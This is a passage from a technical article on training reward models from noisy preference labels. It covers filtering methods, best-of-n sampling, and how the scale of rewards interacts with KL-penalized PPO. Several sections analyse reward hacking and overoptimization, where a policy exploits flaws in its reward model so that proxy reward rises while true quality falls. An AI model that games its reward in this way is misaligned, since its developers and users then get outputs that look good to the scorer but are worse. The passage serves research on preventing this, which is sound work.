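The same split can also come from errors. In the earlier example, 90% of people preferred A and random flips reversed a quarter of the labels, which also produced a recorded split of 70 to 30. On average, 22.5 of the 30 votes for B are reversed votes for A, and 2.5 of the 70 votes for A are reversed votes for B. Removing those 25 labels leaves 67.5 votes against 7.5, which gives the correct margin of 2.20. But small-loss selection can't separate them from the correct labels, because all the votes for B have the same loss. If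 the developer correctly sets it to drop a quarter of the labels, it drops 25 votes for B, and the margin becomes log(70/5), or 2.64. Reversing those 25 votes instead gives 2.94. So this kind of filter overshoots even when the errors are random and the developer knows the rate, whereas robust DPO reaches 2.20 with the same information.

A quota that covers many pairs distorts some more than others. If people split 90 to 10 on a second pair, also with 100 votes, the matching margin is 2.20. At that margin each of the 10 minority votes has a loss of 2.30, so the filter drops these first. A quota of 20% over the 200 labels removes all 40 minority votes, 10 on the clear pair and 30 on the contested one. Neither pair then has a finite best margin, and the data no longer distinguish a clear preference from a contested one.

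Real datasets rarely have 100 votes on one pair. The minority votes are instead scattered over similar pairs, and the filter removes them from those pairs. Accuracy tests don't detect the damage because A ranks above B in every row of the table. A calibration check won't detect it either if the developer cleaned the held-out data with the same filter, because the minority votes are then missing from both the training data and the held-out data.

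### A model that filters its own data

Small-loss selection can also preserve a wrong ranking. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer B, but early in training the reward model gives A a margin of 0.5. Training on the plain loss would correct this to a margin of 0.41 in favour of B. With a 30% quota, the filter drops 30 of the votes for B, since those now have the highest loss. That leaves 40 votes for A and 30 for B, and the best margin is 0.29 in favour of A. In the next epoch the votes for B again have the higher loss, so the filter drops 30 of them again. Researchers call this confirmation bias, because the model's early mistakes affect which data are selected, and training on those data reinforces the mistakes.

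*Co-teaching* is meant to break the loop by training two networks that start from different random weights. Each network selects small-loss examples for the other to train on. If the second network ranks B above A, it selects the votes for B, and the first network can correct its ranking by training on them. The first network's mistakes can also spread to the second, so the exchange helps only while the two make different errors. *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) describes how the networks become more alike over the epochs, select clean data less well and accumulate errors. A later variant, co-teaching+, slows this by selecting only from examples on which the two networks disagree. Two reward models built on the same pretrained language model probably start out more alike than two randomly initialized networks.

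Trusted labels from outside can also break the loop, because the reward model's own mistakes don't affect them. *CleanRM* (2026) proposes using a few clean labels to help learn from noisy feedback, on the grounds that classical denoising methods generally assume one error rate for all examples while real error rates vary. But if the trusted set has only one label per pair, it can't show, for example, that people split 70 to 30 on a pair.

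### Ten reward models and a vote

Wang and colleagues use "preference strength" to mean the average margin their ten reward models give a comparison. To test whether it indicates wrong labels, they sorted the HH-RLHF comparisons by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. Models trained on the two weakest groups ranked held-out pairs worse than chance, and models trained on the next two did about as well as chance. When they reversed the labels in the two weakest groups, accuracy rose to about the level reached with normal data.

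The weakest labels therefore conflict with most of the dataset, but they are not necessarily mistakes. A reward model trained only on minority votes would also rank held-out pairs incorrectly, and reversing its training labels would also correct the rankings.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, the published version of the study, compared several ways of using preference strength. Label flipping reverses a share of the weakest labels, such as the weakest 10%, and leaves the rest alone. The adaptive margin subtracts the strength μ inside the loss:

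loss = −log σ(m − μ)

The paper prints μ outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training, but the description only makes sense with μ inside. For the pair split 70 to 30, suppose μ, the average margin of the ten models, is the correct 0.85. The new loss is then lowest when m − μ is also 0.85, which makes m 1.70. Because the method adds the new estimate to the old one, the reward model implies that 84% of people prefer A, rather than 70%.

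A combined method, LSAM, replaces each label with σ(μ), the probability implied by the ten models' average margin μ. Its loss is lowest at m = μ, regardless of the original label. For the pair about studying for a test, which has a strength of −5.86, the recorded choice gets a target probability of 0.3%, effectively reversing the label. The recorded choice in the near-tie about a running routine gets 50.1%. LSAM therefore relabels the data without pushing any margin to infinity, and the new reward model can be about as well calibrated as the ten old ones.

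Wang and colleagues also plotted the predicted probabilities during training. With plain training, most of them were near 0 or 1 after about 10,000 steps, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. With 10% of the labels reversed, this took only about 5,000 steps. The researchers attribute the faster convergence to the model no longer learning from wrong labels. But both models were overconfident, because accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed around 70%, and a model that is right 70% of the time should not give most pairs a probability near 0 or 1. PPO used the reward models from the end of the first pass over the data, roughly 5,000 steps in, so the relabelled model's probabilities were probably the more extreme when policy training began.

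Even so, its policy was more stable. Wang and colleagues ran PPO on Llama 2 7B without a KL penalty to make differences between the reward models easier to see. With the plain and margin-only reward models, the KL divergence from the starting policy and the perplexity of the responses (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) both rose sharply late in training and fluctuated widely. With the three denoised reward models, the divergence grew steadily.

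GPT-4 then compared the finished policies with one trained on the plain reward model, using 100 prompts per test. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining prompts were ties.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Label flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Flipping and adaptive margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 |
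| LSAM | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

On harmlessness, the denoised reward models clearly produced better policies. On helpfulness, the largest gap was 12 prompts out of 100, which could be chance. On summarization, the pattern reversed, and the adaptive margin alone did much better than flipping alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cleaner data. About 15% of the summary comparisons had negative strength, compared with 25% in HH-RLHF. On summarization, then, a method that enlarges margins improved the policy.

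GPT-4 is a reasonable judge, since it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time and the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions, the policies trained on adjusted reward models also won more often, but they wrote longer answers. The LSAM policy's answers averaged 386 tokens, compared with 338 for the plain policy. If the judge favours longer answers, that could explain part of the gain.

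The PPO curves can't show whether the denoised policies hacked their reward less. KL divergence can rise steadily whether a policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in its reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward models' absolute scores are hard to compare because their ranges differ. The runs also had no independent reward to track quality.

### Two reward models that select for each other

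In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) first tested directly whether training on low-loss comparisons produces better reward models. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and recorded the average and variance of each comparison's loss. They called the half with the lowest average loss robust, the half with the highest average loss non-robust, and the half whose loss varied most ambiguous. The ambiguous group therefore overlaps with the other two.

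Some non-robust labels look plainly wrong. In one example, a user asks what being antisocial means, and the label favours a response that says it doesn't understand the question over one that gives a definition. The ambiguous examples are harder to judge. In one, the preferred pizza recipe opens by congratulating the user on an engagement that nobody mentioned, while the rejected recipe for homemade pizza uses shop-bought dough.

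Zhang and colleagues then trained one reward model on each half and one on the full dataset, and ran PPO with each. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer and how often the opponent's. The opponent's answers are presumably the supervised fine-tuning targets used elsewhere in the paper.

| Training data | Helpfulness, won / lost | Harmlessness, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
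| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust half | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous half | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

Training on the robust half of the data produced a better policy than training on all of it. This is good evidence for the optimistic view of cleaning, because the robust half is the selection that should inflate margins most. But the policy from the non-robust half still won 34% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 20%, which would be surprising if most of that half's labels were wrong. A filter that discards half the data evidently removes many correct labels.

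The paper's proposed method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), uses two reward models and drops fewer comparisons. At the start of each epoch, it sorts the data by margin so that both models see easy comparisons first, which the paper calls a curriculum. Within each batch, each model trains on the comparisons that have the lowest loss under the other model. After training, the developer keeps the model that does better on held-out data.

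CRM drops 20% of each batch on the original data and with 20% of labels flipped, and 30% with 40% flipped. On the original data, the 20% quota moved the contested pair's margin from 0.85 to 1.95. With heavy noise, dropping labels can improve calibration. If everyone prefers A and 40% of the labels are reversed, the plain loss gives a margin of log(60/40), or 0.41. Dropping 30 of the 40 wrong labels in every 100 raises the margin to log(60/10), or 1.79, which is closer to the truth and still finite.

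The filter is less precise than this. With 40% of labels flipped, of the 40% of comparisons with the highest loss under CRM, 83% had reversed labels, compared with 78% under a standard reward model. Sorting may also make the filter less effective, because if the batches follow the sorted order, the last ones contain mostly suspect labels and the filter still has to keep at least 70% of each.

The next table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over five tests that involve three training datasets.

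| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Label smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Robust DPO | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| ROPO | 73.2 | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| CRM | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

CRM performs best at every noise level. The robust losses help a little when 20% of labels are flipped, but at 40% none beats the plain loss on average. This fits the theory for robust DPO, whose loss needs far more data at that flip rate.

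The plain loss's average of 62.8 includes one doubtful score out of five. That score, 66.5, matches, category by category, a result that the paper reports for a different dataset with no flips. Without that test, the plain loss still beats the robust losses, averaging 61.9 against at most 60.3, and CRM averages 67.3. On all five tests, robust DPO would overtake the plain loss only if the plain loss's correct score on the doubtful test were below 63.9.

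CRM also lowered accuracy in particular categories, which the averages don't show. With the original UltraFeedback labels, it raised accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test suite for reward models, from 74.7% to 84.3%, but lowered accuracy on the safety part from 68.7% to 56.3%. With 20% of the labels flipped, it lowered safety accuracy from 76.5% to 57.3%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop in safety accuracy. One possibility is that small-loss selection removes uncommon patterns along with errors, and comparisons that reward a refusal may be uncommon in a dataset of general instructions.

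The most direct evidence of confirmation bias comes from their ablation, a set of runs with parts of the method removed. These are the RewardBench scores after training on HH-RLHF.

| Version | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| One model with the curriculum, no filter | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
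| Two models without the curriculum | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| Full CRM | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

The self-filtering model did better than plain training but worse than a model that saw easy comparisons first and dropped nothing. With 40% flips, it trailed that model by almost four points. The easy-first curriculum alone gained about seven of the ten points that separate full CRM from plain training. Two independently trained reward models, averaged together, scored only 68.8 on the original labels, so a second model alone doesn't explain CRM's gain.

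GPT-4 judged that PPO with CRM's reward model produced better dialogue and summaries than PPO with the alternatives. A DPO version of CRM, in which two policies select data for each other, had an average win rate of 76.3% over nine combinations of task and noise level, compared with 71.6% for robust DPO. Zhang and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and final win rates but not calibration, so the size of CRM's margins during PPO is unknown.

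### Leaving suspect labels unmatched

Small-loss selection compares each label only with the model's prediction for the same example. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, also uses similar examples. It works with single responses labelled good or bad and builds on optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another.

Here each recorded label is a supply and each prediction is a destination. Matching label i to the prediction for example j costs

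‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

where z is a fixed numerical representation of a prompt and response, r the recorded label, r̂ the prediction, and ℓ the ordinary classification loss. A match is cheap if the two examples are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Suppose a label calls a response bad, while the model rates that response and everything similar to it as good. Every available match is then expensive.

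Standard optimal transport would still have to match that label. SelectiveRM uses partial transport, which matches only a share κ of the total and leaves out the labels that match worst. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates. At each training step, the method recomputes the predictions, solves the matching problem and updates the reward model only on the matched labels. The filter also uses representations that stay fixed, so the model's errors can't change them. But the predictions still come from the model, so confirmation bias remains possible.

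Looking at neighbours doesn't stop the method from removing a real minority's labels. If 70 of 100 nearly identical responses are labelled good and 30 bad, and the model predicts 70% for all of them, a bad label has a higher loss than a good one. With κ at 0.8, the method leaves out 20 bad labels, and the best prediction rises to 87.5%, as it does with small-loss selection.

The paper doesn't report calibration, but readers can check it using the mean absolute error and mean squared error, which the paper does report. If a model predicts a probability p and the test label is 0 or 1, the absolute error minus the squared error is always p(1 − p). This is also a calibrated model's average squared error when it predicts p. So a calibrated model's mean absolute error should be twice its mean squared error.

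Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels and tested on unflipped ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, plain training gave a mean squared error of 0.089 and a mean absolute error of 0.273. With binary labels, the absolute error minus the squared error is the squared error implied by the model's confidence. For the plain model this was 0.184, about twice the actual squared error, so the model was underconfident, as one would expect after random flips. SelectiveRM had a squared error of 0.057 and an absolute error of 0.074. Its actual squared error was more than three times the 0.017 implied by its confidence, so the filter made the model more accurate but also overconfident. The figures for HelpSteer and UltraFeedback show the same pattern.

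Filtering doesn't always have this effect. In the same test on PKU-SafeRLHF, Co-teaching's errors were 0.082 and 0.245, so it stayed underconfident. All these figures are for single responses and a small network on top of a frozen language model, so they don't translate directly into margins between two responses.

Pan and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with GRPO and tested them on three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe answers.

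| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA2-7B, plain | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| LLaMA2-7B, SelectiveRM | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. Qwen2.5's improvement on HarmBench amounts to about 36 of 2,000 prompts, and nearly three-quarters of its answers on FFT remained unsafe. The judge counts every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused more often would also have scored better, and the paper has no matching test of helpfulness.

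Pan and colleagues attribute the plain policy's lower scores to reward hacking. To support that, they would have to show that the proxy reward rose without the answers improving, but they don't. They also don't report how safe the policies were before training, which would help in judging the claim. They stopped training after 20 GRPO steps, partly to prevent overoptimization, so an overconfident reward had little opportunity to do harm.

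### Finished policies and the missing true reward

These three studies use language models to judge only finished policies, so they could miss a cleaner reward model that helps at first and does harm later. If true reward peaks higher with the cleaner reward model than with the plain one but then falls faster, the policy trained with the cleaner model will win when training stops near the peak and lose when it runs much longer. To check, researchers would have to plot true reward against proxy reward throughout training, for both filtered and unfiltered data. None of the three studies did this for its own method.

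Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of label noise in a simulation, with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold reward. They ran PPO against two reward models, one trained without added noise and one trained with 30% of the labels flipped. The gold reward improved throughout the run with the first model but fell late in training with the second, where the policy also moved further from its starting point. The finished policy had a win rate of 74.3% with the first model and 48.7% with the second.

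Relabelling that reversed exactly the flipped labels would turn the second dataset into the first, so the simulation shows how much a perfect correction could gain. Small-loss selection also removes correct minority votes, an effect the simulation didn't include.

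## Why best-of-n sampling depends only on the ranking of responses

Robust losses and filters can change reward margins drastically, but best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring response whether it leads by 0.01 or by 10.

Applying a strictly increasing function f to every score for a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-n chooses, because f(s₁) > f(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, so the highest-scoring response still scores highest. For example, doubling the scores, adding ten to them or passing them through the logistic function leaves the choice unchanged. The function can also vary from prompt to prompt, because best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt.

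For the earlier pair on which 90% of people prefer A to B, the margin ranged from 0.41 with label smoothing to unlimited with the sigmoid loss. Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often. Best-of-2 returns A unless both draws are B, so whichever loss trained the reward model, it returns A 75% of the time and raises the average true reward by 0.55. With a KL penalty, the gain ranged from 0.22 to 1.10. Shrinking or stretching margins therefore has no effect on best-of-n, so a robust loss helps only if it reorders the top candidates.

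Rounding can break this rule by giving different responses the same score. In the experiments in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which stored scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, only 6% to 40% of the scores for a prompt were distinct on average. Such ties can only lower the average rank of the response that best-of-n returns. Inflated margins can cause more ties if the developer stores probabilities instead of raw scores. In bfloat16, the logistic function of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1, so responses that scored 8 and 9 tie.

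### Only the top of the ranking counts

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that shows which part of the ranking matters. Sort all the responses a policy might give to a prompt by score, and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. If Q(u) is the average true reward of responses at position u, the average true reward of best-of-n is

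V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Let u be a draw's position in the ranking, measured as the fraction of responses ranked below it. The draw wins only if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws can be the winner, so the winner's position has density nuⁿ⁻¹. This density depends on the scores only through the ranking they produce.

The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near u = 1. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of responses 47% of the time. At n = 100, it comes from the bottom 90% only about once in 38,000 prompts. A filter that corrected every ranking mistake within the bottom 90% could therefore raise pairwise accuracy a lot but almost never change the answer a user sees.

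The same weight determines how far best-of-n moves from the starting policy. It makes a response at position u more likely by a factor of n uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses it returns:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 at n = 10, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula depends only on n and is exact when no scores tie. Gao and colleagues used it for up to 60,000 samples, where the divergence is about 10. They also pointed out that rescaling their proxy scores did not affect best-of-n.

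### Gaussian errors

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent normal error. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for good responses and partly for lucky errors. As Gao and colleagues show, the gold reward makes up this share of the winner's proxy reward on average:

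Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(error) )

The share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold. The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, which gives these results for best-of-100:

| Error variance | Pairs ranked correctly | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
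| 0.25 | 85% | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |

The more accurate reward model gives a lower proxy reward and a higher gold reward, so proxy rewards from two reward models are not comparable. Doubling the noisier model's scores would raise its proxy reward to 7.09 but leave the gold reward at 1.77. To reach a gold reward of 2.24 with the noisier model, a developer would need about 800 samples instead of 100. If cleaning the labels reduces random errors in the ranking, it can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to reach a given gold reward.

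Some evidence supports this simple picture. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model reward optimization as a choice among independent normally distributed rewards, based on a limited number of comparisons. Their theory predicts that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the formula fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. In the theory, noisy labels reduce the guaranteed gain by a constant factor but don't change how it grows.

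With Gaussian errors, the gold reward never falls as n grows. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall, and concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or something besides independent noise contributed to the fall.

### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose one response in 1,000 is very bad, with a gold reward of −5, and the more accurate reward model from the table scores it above all others but is otherwise unchanged. Best-of-n then returns such a response whenever one appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

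| n | Chance of returning the bad response | Gold, error variance 1 | Gold, error variance 0.25 | Gold, error variance 0.25 and the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 2.24 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 2.90 | −2.10 |

At n = 100, the flawed reward model already does worse than the much noisier one. Shrinking its margins would not help, because the bad response would still rank first. (If a developer trains the policy with a KL penalty instead, the size of the bad response's score matters too.)

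A test on held-out pairs would probably miss the flaw. Only 0.2% of random pairs include the bad response, so accuracy falls from 85.2% to 85.1%. Even with 10,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, more than twice the size of the drop. Pairwise accuracy averages over the whole ranking, whereas best-of-1,000 depends almost entirely on the top 1%.

Pairwise accuracy is the right measure for n = 2. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that a second sample helps exactly when the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. For large n, the outcome depends on whether the highest scores belong to correct or wrong answers. If both kinds of score are normally distributed and wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, their top scores eventually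 overtake those of correct answers, at roughly

n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / ( 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ) )

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers have mean 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, the reward model ranks 73.9% of correct–wrong pairs correctly, and the crossover comes at around n = 270,000. If it is 1.3, accuracy is 72.9% and the crossover comes at around n = 260. A difference of one percentage point in accuracy goes with a thousandfold difference in how far the developer can safely sample.

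Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on mathematics and programming problems, using 10,000 responses to each problem. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had larger variance, so this kind of crossover is a practical concern.

The error distribution matters even when errors are independent of quality. Suppose true reward is either 0 or 1 and a response scores 10, so it is either a good response with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. If errors are normal with variance 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the response is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors of scale 1, whose probability falls off exponentially, the ratio is only 2.7, and it stays the same at higher scores. With errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the ratio is 1.5 at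 a score of 10 and 1.04 at a score of 100, so the highest scores carry almost no information about quality. Gui and colleagues prove that as n grows, the true reward from best-of-n approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off below the maximum with Laplace errors, and returns to the starting policy's average with heavy-tailed errors.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real data. They used 13 reward models to rank 32 responses to each prompt in five tasks, and checked whether the top eighth was better than average. It was worse in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. For three of those six reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, picking a program at random worked better than best-of-n. Pairwise accuracy was about as good as directly checking the top responses at predicting where limiting n would help, so it is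 a useful warning sign at small n. But an error that affects one response in 1,000 would appear in only 3% of pools of 32, so this test could hardly have detected it.

If a reward model gives a bad response the top score, robust training could make the error harder to correct, because every correct label against that response contradicts the model's scores and so looks like a mistake. These labels make up at most 0.2% of random comparisons, so small-loss selection that drops 20% of comparisons could easily drop them all. Cleaning is more likely to help if mislabelled comparisons caused the high score.

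### Average error and best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on the damage an imperfect reward model can do. They bound the regret, which is how far the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy's. For large enough n, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + √(n ε²)

R is the largest possible reward, and ε² is the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the starting policy's responses. C measures coverage, or how rarely the starting policy produces what the ideal policy would. If the ideal policy always gives one response that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, C is 100.

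The part with C shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The part with ε grows, because best-of-n can return a response up to n times as often as the starting policy produces it. The average squared error over the responses it returns is therefore at most n ε², and the average error is at most √(n ε²).

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the one-in-1,000 response deserves 0 but scores 1, and all other scores are correct and below 1. Then ε² is 0.001, and the error term is 0.10 at n = 10, 0.32 at n = 100 and 1.0 at n = 1,000. The actual loss is at most 0.01, 0.10 and 0.63, so the bound is loose here. It can't be made much tighter in general, though, because Huang and colleagues construct cases for any n where the regret is about √(n ε²). For a given ε², the loss is greatest when the error is concentrated on responses that turn up about once in n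 draws. Rarer responses seldom appear in the sample, and more common ones can't have errors as large without raising ε².

Rescaling the proxy scores also changes their squared error, but not which response best-of-n picks. Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every proxy score is exactly half the true reward. The ranking is perfect, yet ε² is 0.083 and the error term at n = 100 is 2.9, even though regret can't exceed 1. A robust loss that restored the right scale would reduce the term to zero without changing any choices. So a drop in squared error after cleaning isn't enough to show that best-of-n will improve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure.

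### Soft best-of-n

Margin size does matter in a variant that *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* introduced. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the fixed choice of the top response with a random draw from the n candidates, where candidate i has probability

exp(a sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(a sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of candidate i, and the parameter a controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At a = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as a grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. As n grows with a held fixed, the method approaches the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty of strength β = 1/a.

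If A and B are the only candidates and a = 1, soft best-of-n picks A with probability σ(m), where m is the margin. This probability is 60% with label smoothing's margin of 0.41, 70% with the plain loss's 0.85 and 90% with robust DPO's 2.20. If a loss multiplied every margin by the same factor, the developer could undo the change by adjusting a. But R³M, for example, enlarges the margins of near-ties and shrinks those of clear preferences, so no single value of a can undo both changes.

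If the bad response from the Gaussian example is among 100 candidates, ordinary best-of-n always returns it. With a = 1, soft best-of-n returns it about 45% of the time if its score is 5, and 99% of the time if its score is 10. Halving all the scores would cut the 45% to about 10%. Without the bad response, however, soft best-of-n at a = 1 gives an average gold reward of only about 1.0, compared with 2.24 for ordinary best-of-n. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes the same contrast for questions with two possible answers, where multiplying the scores by a positive number changes the accuracy of a random draw but not that of a fixed choice.

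Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure of error that depends on a:

(1/a) log E[ exp( a (true reward − proxy reward)² ) ]

The average is over the starting policy's responses. When a is close to zero, the measure is the mean squared error that Huang and colleagues use. As a grows and selection becomes stricter, the largest errors count for more, and in the limit only the largest squared error remains. For the one-in-1,000 response on the scale from 0 to 1, the measure is 0.001 near a = 0, 0.31 at a = 10, 0.93 at a = 100 and 1 for ordinary best-of-n.

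The bound for ordinary best-of-n multiplies the square root of the largest squared error by a coverage factor. In this example the factor is at least √1000, or about 32, because the top-scoring response is so rare. The bound is therefore useless as a numerical estimate, since regret can't exceed 1, but it is more informative about the trade-off. When the reward model is perfect, the bound is smallest for ordinary best-of-n, and when the reward model has errors, a moderate value of a can make the bound smaller. Aminian and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter policy, using a language model's judgement as the true reward. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline.

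Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which uses the size of the scores differently. It rejects responses below a threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. The weights grow linearly instead of exponentially, which limits the influence of a single very high score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with the weak reward model OASST lowered the accuracy of the Phi-3-Mini policy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error.

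## Why PPO responds to the size and spread of rewards

PPO weighs reward against a KL penalty, so the size of a response's reward matters as well as its rank. Doubling every score can therefore substantially change the trained policy, although it never changes which response best-of-n returns.

### Where KL-penalized training ends

The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty follows from rewriting the quantity that training maximizes. For any policy π, that quantity equals

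β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

with Z as before. Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales.

Suppose a bad response starts with a probability of 0.001 and every other response scores 0. At β = 1, the bad response's final probability depends on its score as follows:

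| Score of the bad response | Multiplier | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| log 3, or 1.10 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 96% |

The bad response ranks first in every row, so best-of-n gives the same result in all four cases and makes the response at most n times as likely. Exponential weighting has no such cap unless the developer bounds the scores. Under exponential weighting, the bad response's share passes one half at a score of about 6.9, where the multiplier offsets its starting probability of one in a thousand.

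### Reward scale and penalty weight

If a developer multiplies all rewards by c, the quantity to maximize becomes

c × average reward − β KL = c × [ average reward − (β/c) KL ]

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the table, doubling the score from 5 to 10 raises the bad response's share from 13% to 96%, and so does halving β.

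This can mislead anyone who compares reward models at a single β. Suppose a robust loss only halved every score. At β = 1, the bad response's score would fall from 10 to 5 and its share from 96% to 13%. The robust loss would seem to have prevented reward hacking, but the plain reward model at β = 2 would produce the same policy. Halving the scores also halves the incentive to produce good responses.

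Comparing reward models at a single β can also hide an improvement. In the earlier Gaussian example, gold rewards had variance 1 and the noisier reward model added errors with variance 1. At β = 1, exponential weighting raises the average gold reward by 1 and moves the policy a KL divergence of 1 from where it started. If cleaning cuts the error variance to 0.25, the gold reward still rises by 1, but the KL divergence is only 0.63. Lowering β to 0.79 brings the KL divergence back to 1 and increases the gain in gold reward to 1.26.

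Researchers can avoid both mistakes by comparing policies at equal KL divergence, ideally by plotting gold reward against KL for several values of β. They can also tune β separately for each reward model and compare the best policies. Tuning requires a gold reward or an outside judge, because proxy rewards from different models don't share a scale. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes how some PPO implementations adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which comes close to an equal-KL comparison.

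*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) varied the penalty weight and found that looser penalties consistently produced higher rewards and more drift from the original policy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an OpenAI summarization project with models of three sizes, all with a penalty weight of β = 0.05. On validation data, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. If the spread of scores within each prompt differs by the same ratio, the policy trained with the larger reward model had, in effect, a 29% weaker penalty than the policy trained with the smaller one.

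A fixed β doesn't guarantee a similar KL divergence, even among models of the same size. Two of the four runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. The policies from those two runs ran words together into long strings, and the GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

### What normalization cancels

Most implementations normalize rewards somewhere, but whether this makes the rewards' scale irrelevant depends on what the normalization divides. The table shows what happens when a developer multiplies every score by c.

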